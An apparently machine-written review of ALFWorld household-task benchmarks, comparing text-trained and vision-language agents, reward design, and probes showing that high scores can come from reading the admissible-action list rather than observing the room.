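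The evidence that skill learned in text carries over is thin. The text-trained agent's 11-point lead in new rooms is 46 games won against 31, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in 25. The simulator-only agent's lead in familiar rooms is 47 games against 38, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in four. The team also reports the peak score on each set, not the score at a point fixed in advance.

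The transfer test shows how much such choices matter. In that test, a text-trained agent with the same perfect detection and movement scored 37% on the seen set and 26% on the unseen set, compared with 27.1% and 34.3% in the training comparison. If the transfer test's scores are used, text training beats simulator training in familiar rooms as well, but its lead in new rooms shrinks from 11 points to three. It seems safe to conclude that practice in text was about as useful as practice in the simulator, and much faster. It is plausible that text training also generalizes better, but this experiment can't establish that.

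The agent trained in both text and the simulator did no better than the simulator-only agent anywhere. This is puzzling, because even a little practice in the simulator should teach an agent about physical limits that the text game lacks. Alternating between two sets of rules may have slowed learning. Shridhar and colleagues leave to future work the more natural order, which is to train in text first and then add some practice in the simulator.

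### Agents that see only images

To check whether the sentences were useful, the team replaced them with image features, the numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and kept the same commands and controller. One agent used features from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Another used features from inside BUTLER's own detector, so it had much the same visual information as BUTLER, but not in words. A third received no observations.

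| Agent | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full BUTLER | 18.8% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-18 features | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Detector features | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| No observations | 0% | 0% |

BUTLER has the best scores, but in new rooms it beats the better image agent by only five or six games out of 134, which could be luck. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the image agents overfit to familiar rooms and generalize poorly to new ones. But BUTLER's score also falls by almost half in new rooms, and the ResNet-18 agent's falls by 40%. The better case for training in text is BUTLER's lead in familiar rooms, which is a little less likely to be luck.

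The agent without observations scored zero, as one would expect when the objects move between games. A fixed search order can work very well in this game, but only if the agent reads what it finds at each stop and picks up the right object when it appears.

### Agents that choose from the list

Shridhar and colleagues first trained agents to choose from the list of admissible actions. These agents learned the training games quickly but solved no tasks in the simulator. The paper reports this in a few lines of an appendix, without a table, but it may matter more for today's agents than the headline scores do.

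Because the list contains only commands that work, an agent choosing from it never has to learn that the microwave door must be open before it can take the mug out, or that it can't wash a cup while standing in front of the fridge. Shridhar and colleagues say that their agents failed to learn this kind of knowledge. The simulator doesn't filter out impossible commands, so agents need that knowledge there.

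Some of the best recent text agents, including *EVOKE*'s, see the list at every step. They use language models trained on a great deal of text about things like doors and cups, so they might not score zero as the 2020 agents did. But an agent's score with the list is a poor guide to how it would do where no list exists. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell sharply without the list in the text game, which supports this.

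### Goals in people's own words

BUTLER's success rate in the simulator fell by more than half when people wrote the goals. Success on cleaning tasks in new rooms stayed at 22%, while success on pick-two tasks fell from 8% to zero. Because the team ran this test only in the simulator, the 3% success rate doesn't separate failures caused by language from other failures.

*Plan, Eliminate, and Track* (Wu, Min and colleagues, 2023) tested human-written goals in the text game, where the wording is the only added difficulty. With these goals, the GPT-2 model that Micheli and Fleuret had fine-tuned solved 57% of unseen games, down from 95%. It often made one wrong move and then repeated the same command. Wu and colleagues' own agent fell only from 67.5% to 60%. It uses a 530-billion-parameter language model to turn each goal into a short list of sub-tasks, so that "chill" becomes a step the agent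 can recognise. Their table puts these scores beside BUTLER's 3%, which exaggerates the progress because BUTLER got its score in the simulator.

A perfect score on these goals may be impossible because some of them are wrong. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to move a pencil to the other side of the desk, but the game requires it to be on a shelf, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

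### Later versions of the idea

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a better use for the text world than BUTLER's. In *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld*, they use it to train EMMA, an agent that acts in the simulator from images. During training, the system also describes each situation in text, using the simulator's records, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generates a command from that description. Training then makes EMMA favor that command over its own.

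EMMA solved 82% of the 134 unseen tasks from images, and 68% when people had written the goals. A similar model that only imitated recorded demonstrations solved 22%. So a text agent's skill can reach an agent that works from images, but EMMA needed practice in the simulator to absorb it, whereas BUTLER had none. EMMA also types commands like "go to cabinet 1", so it doesn't have to steer. (The same paper lists a 26% score for BUTLER as a text result. It is the simulator score with perfect detection and movement.)

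Skill carries over more easily from images to text. *RoboAgent* (2026) trains a 3B model on images from ALFRED's training tasks and tests it in both forms of ALFWorld. The model solved 94.0% of the unseen tasks in text, where it had no extra training, and 77.6% from images. This gap of 22 games is probably the closest recent measure of how much harder the visual form is, since one model played both. It is smaller than BUTLER's gap, but the two aren't directly comparable because this model learned from images. Cooling was its weakest task type in the simulator, at 57%, and was also one of the worst for BUTLER-Oracle. However, EMMA solved 83% of the cooling tasks, so an agent can do well on them.

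*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026) tested BUTLER's original method on phone screens. In that method, the agent learns only in text and a separate program describes what the camera sees. Xu and Wang trained an agent on text descriptions of simulated phone apps, then gave it a vision-language model to read the screenshots. The agent completed 87.5% of new tasks in text and 43.0% from screenshots.

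They then asked how best to use 2,000 screenshots. Training the agent on them raised its success rate to 55.6%, while training only the screen reader on them raised the agent's success rate to 80.9%. The reader's mistakes were systematic. When it misread an element once, it misread the same element in another episode 73% of the time, compared with the 31% expected if errors were independent. That is why a small set of corrected examples helped so much, and why adding random errors to the text during practice helped much less.

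This supports Shridhar and colleagues' decision to build BUTLER from parts that others could improve separately. It is weaker evidence about kitchens, where objects have sizes and an agent can bump into furniture. Phone screens also repeat, and more than a third of those in the test were identical to ones in the reader's training data. When Xu and Wang left an app out of that training, the reader still made far fewer mistakes on it than before training, but the agent completed no more tasks in that app.

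## How are vision-language models tested on ALFWorld?

BUTLER's text agent received only a detector's description of each room. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so it can use images of the room directly. In ALFWorld, these models score far lower from images than the best text agents do from text. Their scores are also harder to compare, because some of the models received a written description of the scene along with the image.

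### One turn of the visual game

*Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test format that several later teams adopted. At each turn, the model gets the goal, an image of the agent's current view, and a list of the commands that would work at that moment. Shridhar and colleagues had no such list in the simulator in 2020, but the visual environment in these later studies supplies one. The model replies with its reasoning and a command, such as "cool apple 1 with fridge 1", in separate labelled fields. A program extracts the command and passes it to the environment, which carries it out and draws the next view. During training, if the reply contains no usable command, the program chooses one from the list at random.

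The commands are the same high-level ones as in the text game, so the model doesn't steer. It also doesn't need to aim, because it can pick up an object by naming it. *RoboAgent* trained its 3B model to draw a box around the target object but ignored the box during tests, because the simulator doesn't use it.

Bang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent*, tested a model that had to choose each low-level interaction and mark its target with a box. They used the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks plus versions in people's own words, for 429 in total. The model solved 85.8%, or 86.5% when it could sample another action after a failure. It didn't have to search the room or plan the chore, because it followed an expert's route between objects and received the subgoals in advance.

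Their tests of untrained models show that aiming is a separate skill from choosing what to do. They measured aim by dividing the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the right next action and object 72% of the time, but its overlap averaged only 24%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 86% of the time and averaged 61% overlap. A test that requires only a command like "take mug 1 from countertop 1" can't detect poor aim.

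### The description beside the picture

ALFWorld can send the text game's description of the scene along with each image. A model that gets both can ignore the image and play the text game.

In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models' written reasoning drew heavily on the one-sentence description, so they replaced it with the model's own past commands. They also tested two earlier agents in the new setting, both built on the open 7B model LLaVA. The first had only been trained to imitate commands from GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model. The second had then been trained further with Zhai and colleagues' reinforcement learning.

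| Agent | Image and description | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B after imitation | 18% | 6% |
| LLaVA-7B after Zhai and colleagues' training | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4V, untrained on the game | 20% | not tested |
| Gemini, untrained on the game | 14% | not tested |
| MiniGPT-4 after imitating a script | not tested | 16% |
| GTR | not tested | 17% |

Both agents scored with and without the description lost at least two thirds of their success without it. The comparison is slightly inexact because the scores in the first column come from earlier work and the image-only agents also had the command history. But the history should have helped them, so it can't explain the drop.

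The RoboAgent paper's comparison table does not mark this difference. Under visual observation, it lists Zhai and colleagues' agent at 21.7% and GTR at 17.0%, but GTR did not have the description and Zhai and colleagues' agent did. The table therefore makes GTR look worse, although with images alone it scored 17% and the other agent scored 4%.

A model tested without the scene description still needs some text, because its commands must use names such as "mug 2" that a picture doesn't show. In GTR, the list of allowed commands provides these names. In one failed game, the goal was to put a keychain in a safe, and the model reasoned that it should go to the safe because the list included one. An entry such as "take keychain 1 from drawer 2" would also reveal the keychain's location. "Image only" therefore means an image without a scene description, and part of an agent's score may still come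 from reading.

### Reward is not success

Papers on visual agents often plot the reward during training beside the success rate. GTR's reward for one command is

r = 50 × (goal reached) + 1 × (subgoal reached) − 1 × (command not allowed)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up these rewards gives the total for an episode. The 50 makes winning matter most, the subgoals give the model something to learn from before its first win, and the penalty discourages commands that are not on the list.

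A higher total doesn't always mean more wins. Suppose agent A wins one game in ten but types ten disallowed commands in every game. It averages 5 points from wins and loses 10 for the commands, which makes −5 before any credit for subgoals. Agent B never wins. It picks up the right object in every game, then stands still until time runs out, so it averages +1 if picking up the object counts as a subgoal.

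Wei and colleagues ran most of their GTR experiments on a card game in which the model has to combine four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. A correct expression earns 10 points. A small network trained from scratch never won and averaged −1.12 points. GTR won 17.5% of games but averaged −2.17, because it made more illegal moves.

Training choices also affect the total reward. GTR's training ends an episode early when the agent keeps repeating a useless command, which limits the penalties without adding a win. It also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so at the start of the game, a win on the sixth command is worth 50 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 29.5 points and a win on the thirtieth is worth about 2.4. Winning the same games faster therefore earns much more reward without changing the success rate. Other teams use different reward scales, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a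 loss, so only the success rate can be compared across papers.

### Reinforcement learning from images

Zhai and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet trained a whole vision-language model by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. They used PPO, a standard method that makes rewarded choices more likely while limiting how far each update can go. PPO needs to know how probable the agent's choice was, and here the choice arrives at the end of a paragraph of reasoning. They computed it as

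log π(a) = λ × log p(reasoning) + log p(command)

On ALFWorld, the log-probability of the model's reasoning averaged −20.3 and that of its command −0.4. In an unweighted sum, the reasoning would make up 98% of the total, although only the command affects the room. The reasoning term was therefore multiplied by a factor λ between 0.2 and 0.5, but even at 0.2 it makes up about 91% of the total.

A 7B model reached a 22% success rate, two points above GPT-4V, but that margin is well within the noise for a test this size. The model was first trained to imitate GPT-4V's commands, and reinforcement learning then added about four points. All of these agents could read the scene description.

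#### Thought collapse

When Wei and colleagues ran this kind of training without the description, performance fell as training went on, which they attribute to "thought collapse". The reasoning became less varied and stopped referring to what the model was seeing, and the commands became useless. In the keychain game, seven of the first nine commands were "look". The model kept reasoning that the image gave no useful information and that looking around seemed sensible, and then got the same view again.

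Their explanation is that the reward depends only on the command, but PPO also strengthens or weakens the much longer reasoning, whether or not it made sense. In short tasks the reward is a good enough guide, but in long ones the errors build up. A 13B model and twice as much training didn't prevent the collapse.

The shaped reward may also have contributed. "Look" is always allowed, so an agent that only looks gets a total reward of zero. An agent that explores and sometimes gets a name wrong ends below zero unless it reaches subgoals or wins. For a model that almost never wins, repeating "look" is a reasonable way to avoid losing points.

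GTR, short for Guided Thought Reinforcement, adds a second model that corrects the reasoning. At each training step, GPT-4o gets the image, the goal, the past commands, the allowed commands and the agent's reasoning. It checks whether the agent has identified what is in view, chosen the right next subgoal and picked a command that serves it. If not, it writes a better version. Training then combines two objectives:

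loss = PPO loss on the commands + imitation loss on the corrected reasoning

The agent learns to reason like the corrected text while learning from the reward which commands work. All past corrections stay in the training data, as in DAgger. In the card game, training fell back towards collapse when the team phased out the corrections, and results were worse when the agent imitated GPT-4o's commands as well as its reasoning.

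In ALFWorld, GTR reached 17%, four times the score of the agent trained on reward alone but only one point more than MiniGPT-4, an older open model that had only imitated a script. The 17% is the highest point on the training curve, and picking the peak favours lucky results. GTR's scores on the six task types would average 20% if weighted by the task mix of the unseen set, and 23% by that of the seen set, so the 17% probably came from games outside the standard sets.

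#### A teacher made from old copies

Asking GPT-4o for a correction at every step is slow and expensive. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) replaced it with a teacher built from the agent's own history. After each update, the method saves a copy of the model and merges all the copies so far into one. The merge drops the smallest changes to each parameter, uses a weighted vote to choose whether the parameter should go up or down, and averages the copies that changed it in that direction. In the card game, the merged model was steadier and usually better than the latest copy, so it could guide the next round.

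In one version, the merged model writes its own reasoning and the agent imitates it. In the other, the merged model only calculates how likely it would have been to produce the agent's reasoning, and the agent loses reward when its reasoning differs too much from what the merged model would write. The second version is faster because rating a text takes one pass through the model, while writing it takes one pass per token.

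The experiments started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model than LLaVA, and ran for four times as many training steps as before. The costs below are for guidance only and exclude training the agent.

| Method | Best success rate, images only | Training time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone (Zhai and colleagues) | 8% | 70 hours | $0 |
| GTR with GPT-4o as corrector | 16% | 164 hours | $146 |
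| GTR-Turbo, imitation | 12% | 118 hours | $152 |
| GTR-Turbo, rating | 15% | 78 hours | $101 |

The rating version halves GTR's training time at about the same score. With 134 games, a score of 15% has a margin of error of about six points, so the last three rows can't be ranked. The paper's headline 60% saving in compute cost comes from the card game. On ALFWorld, the saving is 31%, and the imitation version costs slightly more than GPT-4o did.

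All of these agents scored far below much larger models that had no training on the game. With images only, GPT-4o solved 42% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 32%. The trained 7B agent had easily beaten its teacher in the card game, but in ALFWorld the teacher still scored more than twice as high. An agent needs general knowledge to recognise household objects and guess where they are kept, and a small model can't pick that up from a few hundred games, so the choice of starting model also matters. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with GTR-Turbo and no prior imitation stage, scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which solved 21%.

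### The best scores from images

In April 2026, *RoboAgent* completed 77.6% of unseen tasks with a 3B model, a result in a different range. The model splits each decision into smaller questions. Using different prompts, it plans which question comes next, guesses where an object might be, checks whether it is in view, describes its state, writes the commands and reports whether they worked.

The main difference from GTR is in the training data. The developers took the correct answer to each small question from the simulator's records, which hold the location and outline of every object. A model that looks in the wrong cabinet therefore learns where the object was, whereas training on reward would only teach it that it had failed.

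After learning from expert demonstrations alone, the model solved 44.8% of the tasks. Training on corrected answers to its own games raised this to 73.1%. Reinforcement learning added a final 4.5 points, or six games.

RoboAgent's 77.6% is the highest score in its own paper's comparison table, but the table leaves out EMMA, which scored 82% in 2023. RoboAgent's training is heavier than EMMA's in some ways, with more than a million examples, and its model must also handle human-written instructions from another benchmark. Both agents had privileged information about the room during training, and no agent trained on reward alone has come close to their scores.

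### Images against text

The fairest way to measure how much an agent's score drops when it works from images is to run the same agent in both the text and visual versions of the game, but few papers do this. RoboAgent's tables allow three comparisons of decreasing quality. The second uses SEEA-R1, a 2025 reinforcement learning method whose scores RoboAgent quotes from the SEEA-R1 paper.

| Agent | From images | From text, unseen tasks | What the two tests share |
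|---|---|---|---|
| RoboAgent, 3B | 77.6% | 94.0% | the same trained model |
| SEEA-R1, 7B | 36.0% | 85.1% | the same method, but separate models for images and text |
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 83.6% | the same model, probably with different prompts |

The gap between text and image scores is 16 points in the first row and about 60 in the last. Other papers give different scores for GPT-4o, 42% from images in the GTR-Turbo tests and 65.7% from text in Choudhury and Sodhi's, which shrink the gap to 24 points. The untrained model does score lower with images, but the size of the drop depends about as much on the prompt as on the images.

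GTR and GTR-Turbo have no text-game scores to compare with their visual ones. The nearest text result is GiGPO's 90.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model of the same size and generation as GTR-Turbo's model, against 15% for GTR-Turbo. Vision may not explain the whole gap, because the visual agent had far less practice. GTR-Turbo's agent trained for 20,000 commands, which is 400 games if each runs to 50 steps, while a typical GRPO run in the text game covers 32,000 games. Visual agents get less practice because drawing each scene slows the simulator, and nobody has shown how much of the gap would remain with equal practice.

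The untrained models in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025, so their visual scores are a poor guide to how well the frontier models of late 2026 would perform when given images.

### When a "vision-language agent" sees only text

A vision-language model can also play the text game, and a paper's title or abstract may not make clear which form of ALFWorld it uses. A recent example is *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that learn from games played with written advice and later have to play without it. With ordinary training, the agents still cited the missing advice in 16% of test games for the 4B model and 34% for the 9B model. Their method trains the agent without the sentences that cite missing advice, which cut the rates to 4% and 2%.

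Both models belong to the Qwen3.5 family and can read images, but according to the paper's supplement, they played the original TextWorld version of ALFWorld, with written observations and a limit of 50 actions. The best score was 96.4% over all 274 tasks, from the 4B model after further training with GRPO, so it is not evidence of better visual skill than RoboAgent, which scored 77.6%. Of the paper's three benchmarks, only ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, uses images.

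Liu and colleagues' results are sound as text scores. They are good, but such scores are now common in this game. The same model, trained with GRPO from the start and without their method, solved 92.0% of tasks. The results don't measure how well the model would recognise a mug on a cluttered countertop.

A paper's description of the environment, often in an appendix, usually shows whether a model was tested on the text game or the visual one. Mentions of TextWorld or textual observations indicate the text game, and rendered images indicate the visual one. A paper reporting a visual test should also state whether the scene description was removed. A score much above EMMA's 82% suggests the text game, where it would be ordinary, because it would be a record from images.

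## Does a high score show that the agent observes what happens?

An agent that gets the admissible-action list can win ALFWorld's text games without reading any description of what is in the room. Chen and Chen showed this in November 2026. They wrote a simple script that wins every unseen game while checking one fact at each place it visits, and they showed that the list contains this fact. Scores above 90% are common in the text game. Researchers tend to read them as a sign that an agent looks for an object, notices when it appears and keeps track of what its commands have done, but an agent with the list may not need to do all of this to score that high.

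They then changed what trained agents see and measured the effect. The agents use both the descriptions and the list, but the best agent wins most of its games with only one of the two. Most agents take little notice when the game reports that a command failed.

### A script that wins every unseen game

Chen and Chen's script, Patrol, contains no language model. For each class of object, it ranks the classes of receptacle by how often they held such objects in the training games. In a new game, it visits the receptacles in that order, opens the closed ones and checks each for an object of the right class. Once it finds one, it runs a fixed sequence of actions for the task type.

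In one unseen game, the goal is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Patrol's ranking sends it to cabinet 6, then cabinet 5, then cabinet 4, where it finds a bowl. It takes the bowl, goes to the sink, washes it, goes back and puts it in a cabinet. It wins in ten commands, eight for these steps and two that presumably open closed cabinets. Patrol ignores everything else in the game's replies, including whether the washing worked.

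Patrol won all 134 unseen games and 138 of the 140 seen ones. The hand-coded expert, which can consult the game's internal facts, won 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones. Patrol averaged 9.7 commands on the unseen games. The shortest solutions to those games average about 5.6 commands when the agent knows where everything is, so Patrol spent only about four commands per game on searching.

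Patrol lost two seen games because it never reached the object. In one, the ladle was on a dining table that Patrol ranked after 27 cabinets. If the cabinets were all closed, checking them would take 54 commands, which is more than an episode allows. The other loss was the game in which the script was at a drawer and could not "go to" the desk at the same location.

A perfect score for Patrol doesn't show that language models play the same way. People wrote Patrol's sequences knowing that a fridge cools things, but a language model has to supply that knowledge itself. Patrol does show that an agent can score 100% on the unseen set without remembering what it has seen or checking what its commands did, so a high success rate alone can't prove that an agent does either.

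Patrol needs feedback at every stop, though only one fact each time, and Shridhar and colleagues' agent without observations won no games. Chen and Chen's description of ALFWorld as solvable "open-loop", an engineering term for acting without feedback, is therefore slightly too strong.

Simple programs have exposed weaknesses in other benchmarks too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some tasks the right response is to refuse a refund, and τ-bench mostly checks that the database ends in the correct state. Chen and Chen recommend publishing a script's score beside every success rate, so that readers know how much a simple routine can achieve.

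### What the command list gives away

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* prints a prompt in which the list of commands repeats every object named in the observation. The agent must clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and it has just arrived at dining table 2. The observation names seven objects there: a cup, a pepper shaker, a plate, a potato, a salt shaker, a soap bottle and a spoon. The list has seven "take" commands, one for each object. Neither includes a mug, so the agent could learn from either that it should move on.

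The list also makes up for a short memory. The agent's prompt includes only its last two steps, but a command such as "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" appears on the list only when the agent is standing at the microwave with the egg in its hand.

In one game from the same paper, the agent takes an egg from countertop 2, goes to the microwave and opens it. It then writes in its reasoning that the egg is back on countertop 2, although it is still holding the egg. It types the correct heating command anyway, after noting that the command is available. A reader who saw only the result would think that the agent had kept track of the egg.

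To test how well a script can do with the list alone, Chen and Chen ran a second version of Patrol that ignores the observation and checks whether the list contains a command to take the target. In the bowl game, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears in the list only once the script has found the right cabinet. This version also won all 134 unseen games, in the same 9.7 commands on average, and 136 of the 140 seen games.

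They then added decoys, false entries for taking the target at every receptacle, so the list no longer showed where the object was. The version that reads the list won only 25 unseen games (18.7%). It won none of the heating or pick-two tasks, where nothing else can work until the script is holding the object. The version that reads the observation still won every game.

Researchers still give agents this list. *TAPO* (2026), a July paper on training agents to predict the game's replies, includes it in its ALFWorld prompts, as does *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, from October.

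### An earlier warning from text adventures

The same problem had come up in older text games. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested whether a game-playing agent needed to understand the text at all.

Their agent was a small network that scored each valid command and learned by trial and error. It played 12 text adventures, including *Zork I*. In one version, the researchers replaced every observation and command with a hash, a number that a fixed function computes from the text, and turned each hash into a random vector. Two sentences that differed by one word therefore got unrelated vectors, and a person could hardly have played the game in this form.

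With the scrambled text, the agent averaged 25% of the maximum score, against 21% with real text, and did worse on only one of the 12 games. When the agent could read the commands but its only observation was the name of its location, its average fell to 12%. So the agent needed to tell situations apart but didn't need to know what the words meant.

ALFWorld's unseen rooms guard against part of this problem. Yao and colleagues trained and tested their agent in the same games, where it could memorise which numbers led to points. An agent that knew rooms only by such numbers could not use what it had memorised in a room it had never seen.

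The point about the list of valid commands does apply to ALFWorld. Yao and colleagues noted that listing a command such as "unlock box" reveals that there is a locked box. They called for agents that write their own commands and for tests on games the agents have not played. ALFWorld provides new games, but most recent agents still see the list.

### Taking information away from trained agents

Chen and Chen tested six open models in a set of experiments called LOOKOUT. Two were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B and 7B parameters, untrained on the game. The other four were versions that other researchers had trained on the game by reinforcement learning. Three of these are 1.5B models, one each trained with PPO, GRPO and GiGPO, the method that also credits single steps. The fourth is a 7B model trained with GiGPO. Each agent played with the prompt from its own training, which contains the goal, the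 last two steps, the current observation and the list.

The agents played full games under these changes:

- **Emptied observations:** the prompt contains no observations, past or present, but keeps the true list.
- **Decoy list:** at every receptacle, the list includes false commands for taking the target.
- **Failing commands:** each valid command that handles an object has a 30% chance of failing. The room then stays as it was and the game replies "Nothing happens."
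- **Hints:** the goal comes with the name of a receptacle that holds the target (a true hint) or one that doesn't (a false hint).

The changes do not alter the goal's wording, whereas *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) shortens goals to keywords such as "kettle shelf".

The table gives success rates on the 134 unseen games.

| Agent | Normal | Observations emptied | Decoy list | Emptied and decoy | True hint | False hint | Failing commands |
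|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| 1.5B, PPO | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% | 73.9% | 34.3% | 41.8% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 77.6% | 38.8% | 52.2% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 91.8% | 61.9% | 67.2% |
| 7B, untrained | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 36.6% | 3.0% | 10.4% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 99.3% | 64.9% | 87.3% |

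The 7B GiGPO agent normally won 123 of the unseen games. It still won 100 when the list was all it could read about the room, and 112 when it had the observations but decoys made the list misleading. With both changes, it won 32. The pattern was the same on the seen games, where it won 97.1% normally, 78.6% with empty observations, 89.3% with decoys and 35.0% with both.

The agent can therefore use either source when the other fails, which is both a strength and a weakness. It differs from the Patrol version that reads only the list, which failed most of its games because of the decoys.

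An agent could in principle win without observations, even with decoys on the list. At each stop, it would have to try to take the target and then check the list for a command to put the object down, since that command appears only when the agent is holding something. The trained agents seldom managed this, perhaps because their training didn't require it.

The 1.5B agents differ in how much they depend on observations. Without observations, the agent trained with GRPO kept less than a third of its wins, while the one trained with GiGPO kept about two thirds. Their normal scores, 60.5% and 79.1%, don't show this difference.

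#### Hints

When given a correct hint about where the object was, the 7B GiGPO agent won 133 of 134 tasks. Most of its losses without a hint therefore came from searching for the object rather than from doing the chore. The same kind of hint raised the 1.5B GiGPO agent's score to 91.8%, equal to the 7B agent's score without a hint.

The 7B agent won 36 fewer games when given a false hint. It went to the named receptacle first in every unseen game, which is sensible when it has no reason to doubt its instructions. But one wasted trip uses only a command or two out of 50, so it can't explain the losses. The prompt is the likelier cause, because the hint is part of the goal, which appears at every step, while the record of having looked there disappears after two steps. The agent might therefore keep going back, but Chen and Chen don't report whether it did.

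### Editing one moment at a time

A full game mixes many decisions, so Chen and Chen also tested single moments. They took 1,376 situations from games that the hand-coded expert had won and made small edits that should change the agent's next command. There were four kinds:

- adding the target to a place where the expert found nothing and moved on (400 situations)
- removing the target from a place where the expert took it (247)
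- replacing the game's confirmation of a successful command with "Nothing happens." (381)
- showing a closed receptacle as open and empty (348)

They made each edit in the observation, in the list, or in both, and sampled eight replies from the agent each time. They measured the agent's responsiveness to an edit as

R = σ × [π(A | edited prompt) − π(A | original prompt)]

A is the command the edit should affect, and π is the agent's probability of choosing it. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make the command more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. Suppose the agent never tries to take a mug from an empty countertop, but does so in six of eight replies once the researchers add a mug. Its responsiveness is 6/8 − 0 = 0.75. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0, and one that always changes its choice accordingly scores 1.

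The table gives the average over the four kinds of edit, then a breakdown of the edits made in both places. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming the four kinds count equally.

| Agent | Observation edited | List edited | Both edited | Both edited, "Nothing happens." only | Both edited, other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
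| 1.5B, PPO | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

The 7B GiGPO agent responds more to the observation, and the 1.5B agent responds more to the list. As a control, Chen and Chen added an unrelated object or changed the order of the objects. These edits changed the 7B agent's choices about as much as resampling its replies did (0.21 against 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the agent wasn't reacting to just any change in the text.

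The last column is more favourable to the agents than Chen and Chen's summary. When the observation and the list agree, the two GiGPO agents respond more than 90% of the time to an object that appears or disappears, or to a door that is open instead of closed. Training roughly doubled this figure for the 7B model. These agents notice such changes, at least when they affect the next command.

The first two columns probably understate how much the agents read. The prompt tells the agent to choose a command from the list, even when a mug appears in the observation and the list has no command to take it. An agent that leaves the mug alone may have read the observation and followed the prompt.

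### When a command fails

The agents' clearest weakness is handling failed commands. When an edit replaced a confirmation with "Nothing happens.", five of the six models almost always carried on as if the command had worked. The exception was the 1.5B agent trained with GRPO, at 0.30, although the GiGPO agents win more games than it does.

In the test with failing commands, Patrol wins only if none of its essential commands fails, because it doesn't check its results. A simple placing task needs two commands that can fail, taking and putting down, so the chance of winning is 0.7² = 49%. The chance is 34% for tasks with a cleaning, heating or cooling step and 24% for pick-two tasks. At these rates, Patrol should win about 50 of the 134 unseen games, and it won 45 (33.6%). When Chen and Chen made it repeat any command that got "Nothing happens.", it won all 134 again, with fewer than two extra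 commands on average.

The 7B GiGPO agent won 117 games, far more than the unchecked script and only six fewer than normal, a difference that could be luck. But it immediately repeated a failed command in only 13 of 403 cases. According to Chen and Chen, it notices the failure later, when the next command it needs is missing from the list. If the agent fails to pick up an egg, for example, it may walk to the microwave, find no command for heating an egg and have to go back. This added 7.4 steps per game, which a 50-step limit leaves room for. Under the 25 or 30 steps that some papers allow, the agent would probably lose more games.

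The agents had little reason to learn to check the results of their actions, because a command from the list almost always works in the normal game. Checking would matter for a robot, whose grip sometimes slips.

#### Agents that repeat themselves

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a similar weakness with a different method. They trained one agent with GRPO on ALFWorld tasks alone. For another, they added episodes with no goal, where the reward was the share of the room's places, objects and possible actions the agent discovered. They then examined the games each agent lost.

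| In lost games | Trained on tasks only | Trained on tasks and exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | 63.4% | 24.9% |
| Loops | 16.0% | 7.7% |
| Information-seeking actions | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| Recovery from errors | 0.0% | 20.1% |

In one failed game, the agent trained on tasks alone had to cool a mug. It used each of its last five commands to try "cool mug 1 with fridge 1" while away from the fridge, and got "Nothing happens." each time.

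The zero for recovery looks worse than it is, because it covers only lost games and so leaves out any game in which the agent made a mistake, recovered and won. Ye and colleagues' 7B agent trained on tasks alone won 94.4% of its games, so its losses would be a small and unrepresentative group.

#### Error messages in the history

Failures may also hurt an agent's performance by staying in its history. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-8B wins fewer ALFWorld games when failed commands and error messages fill more of its history. Harder games also produce more errors, so this link alone doesn't show that the messages cause the losses.

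Some training methods try to make agents attend to the game's replies. *TAPO* has the model predict the next observation, word for word, from the current observation and command. Chen and Chen's results suggest that inattention to replies is a real weakness. It is less clear whether prediction fixes it, because an earlier audit of a related method found that agents improved almost as much when they trained on wrong replies.

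### Do larger models observe more?

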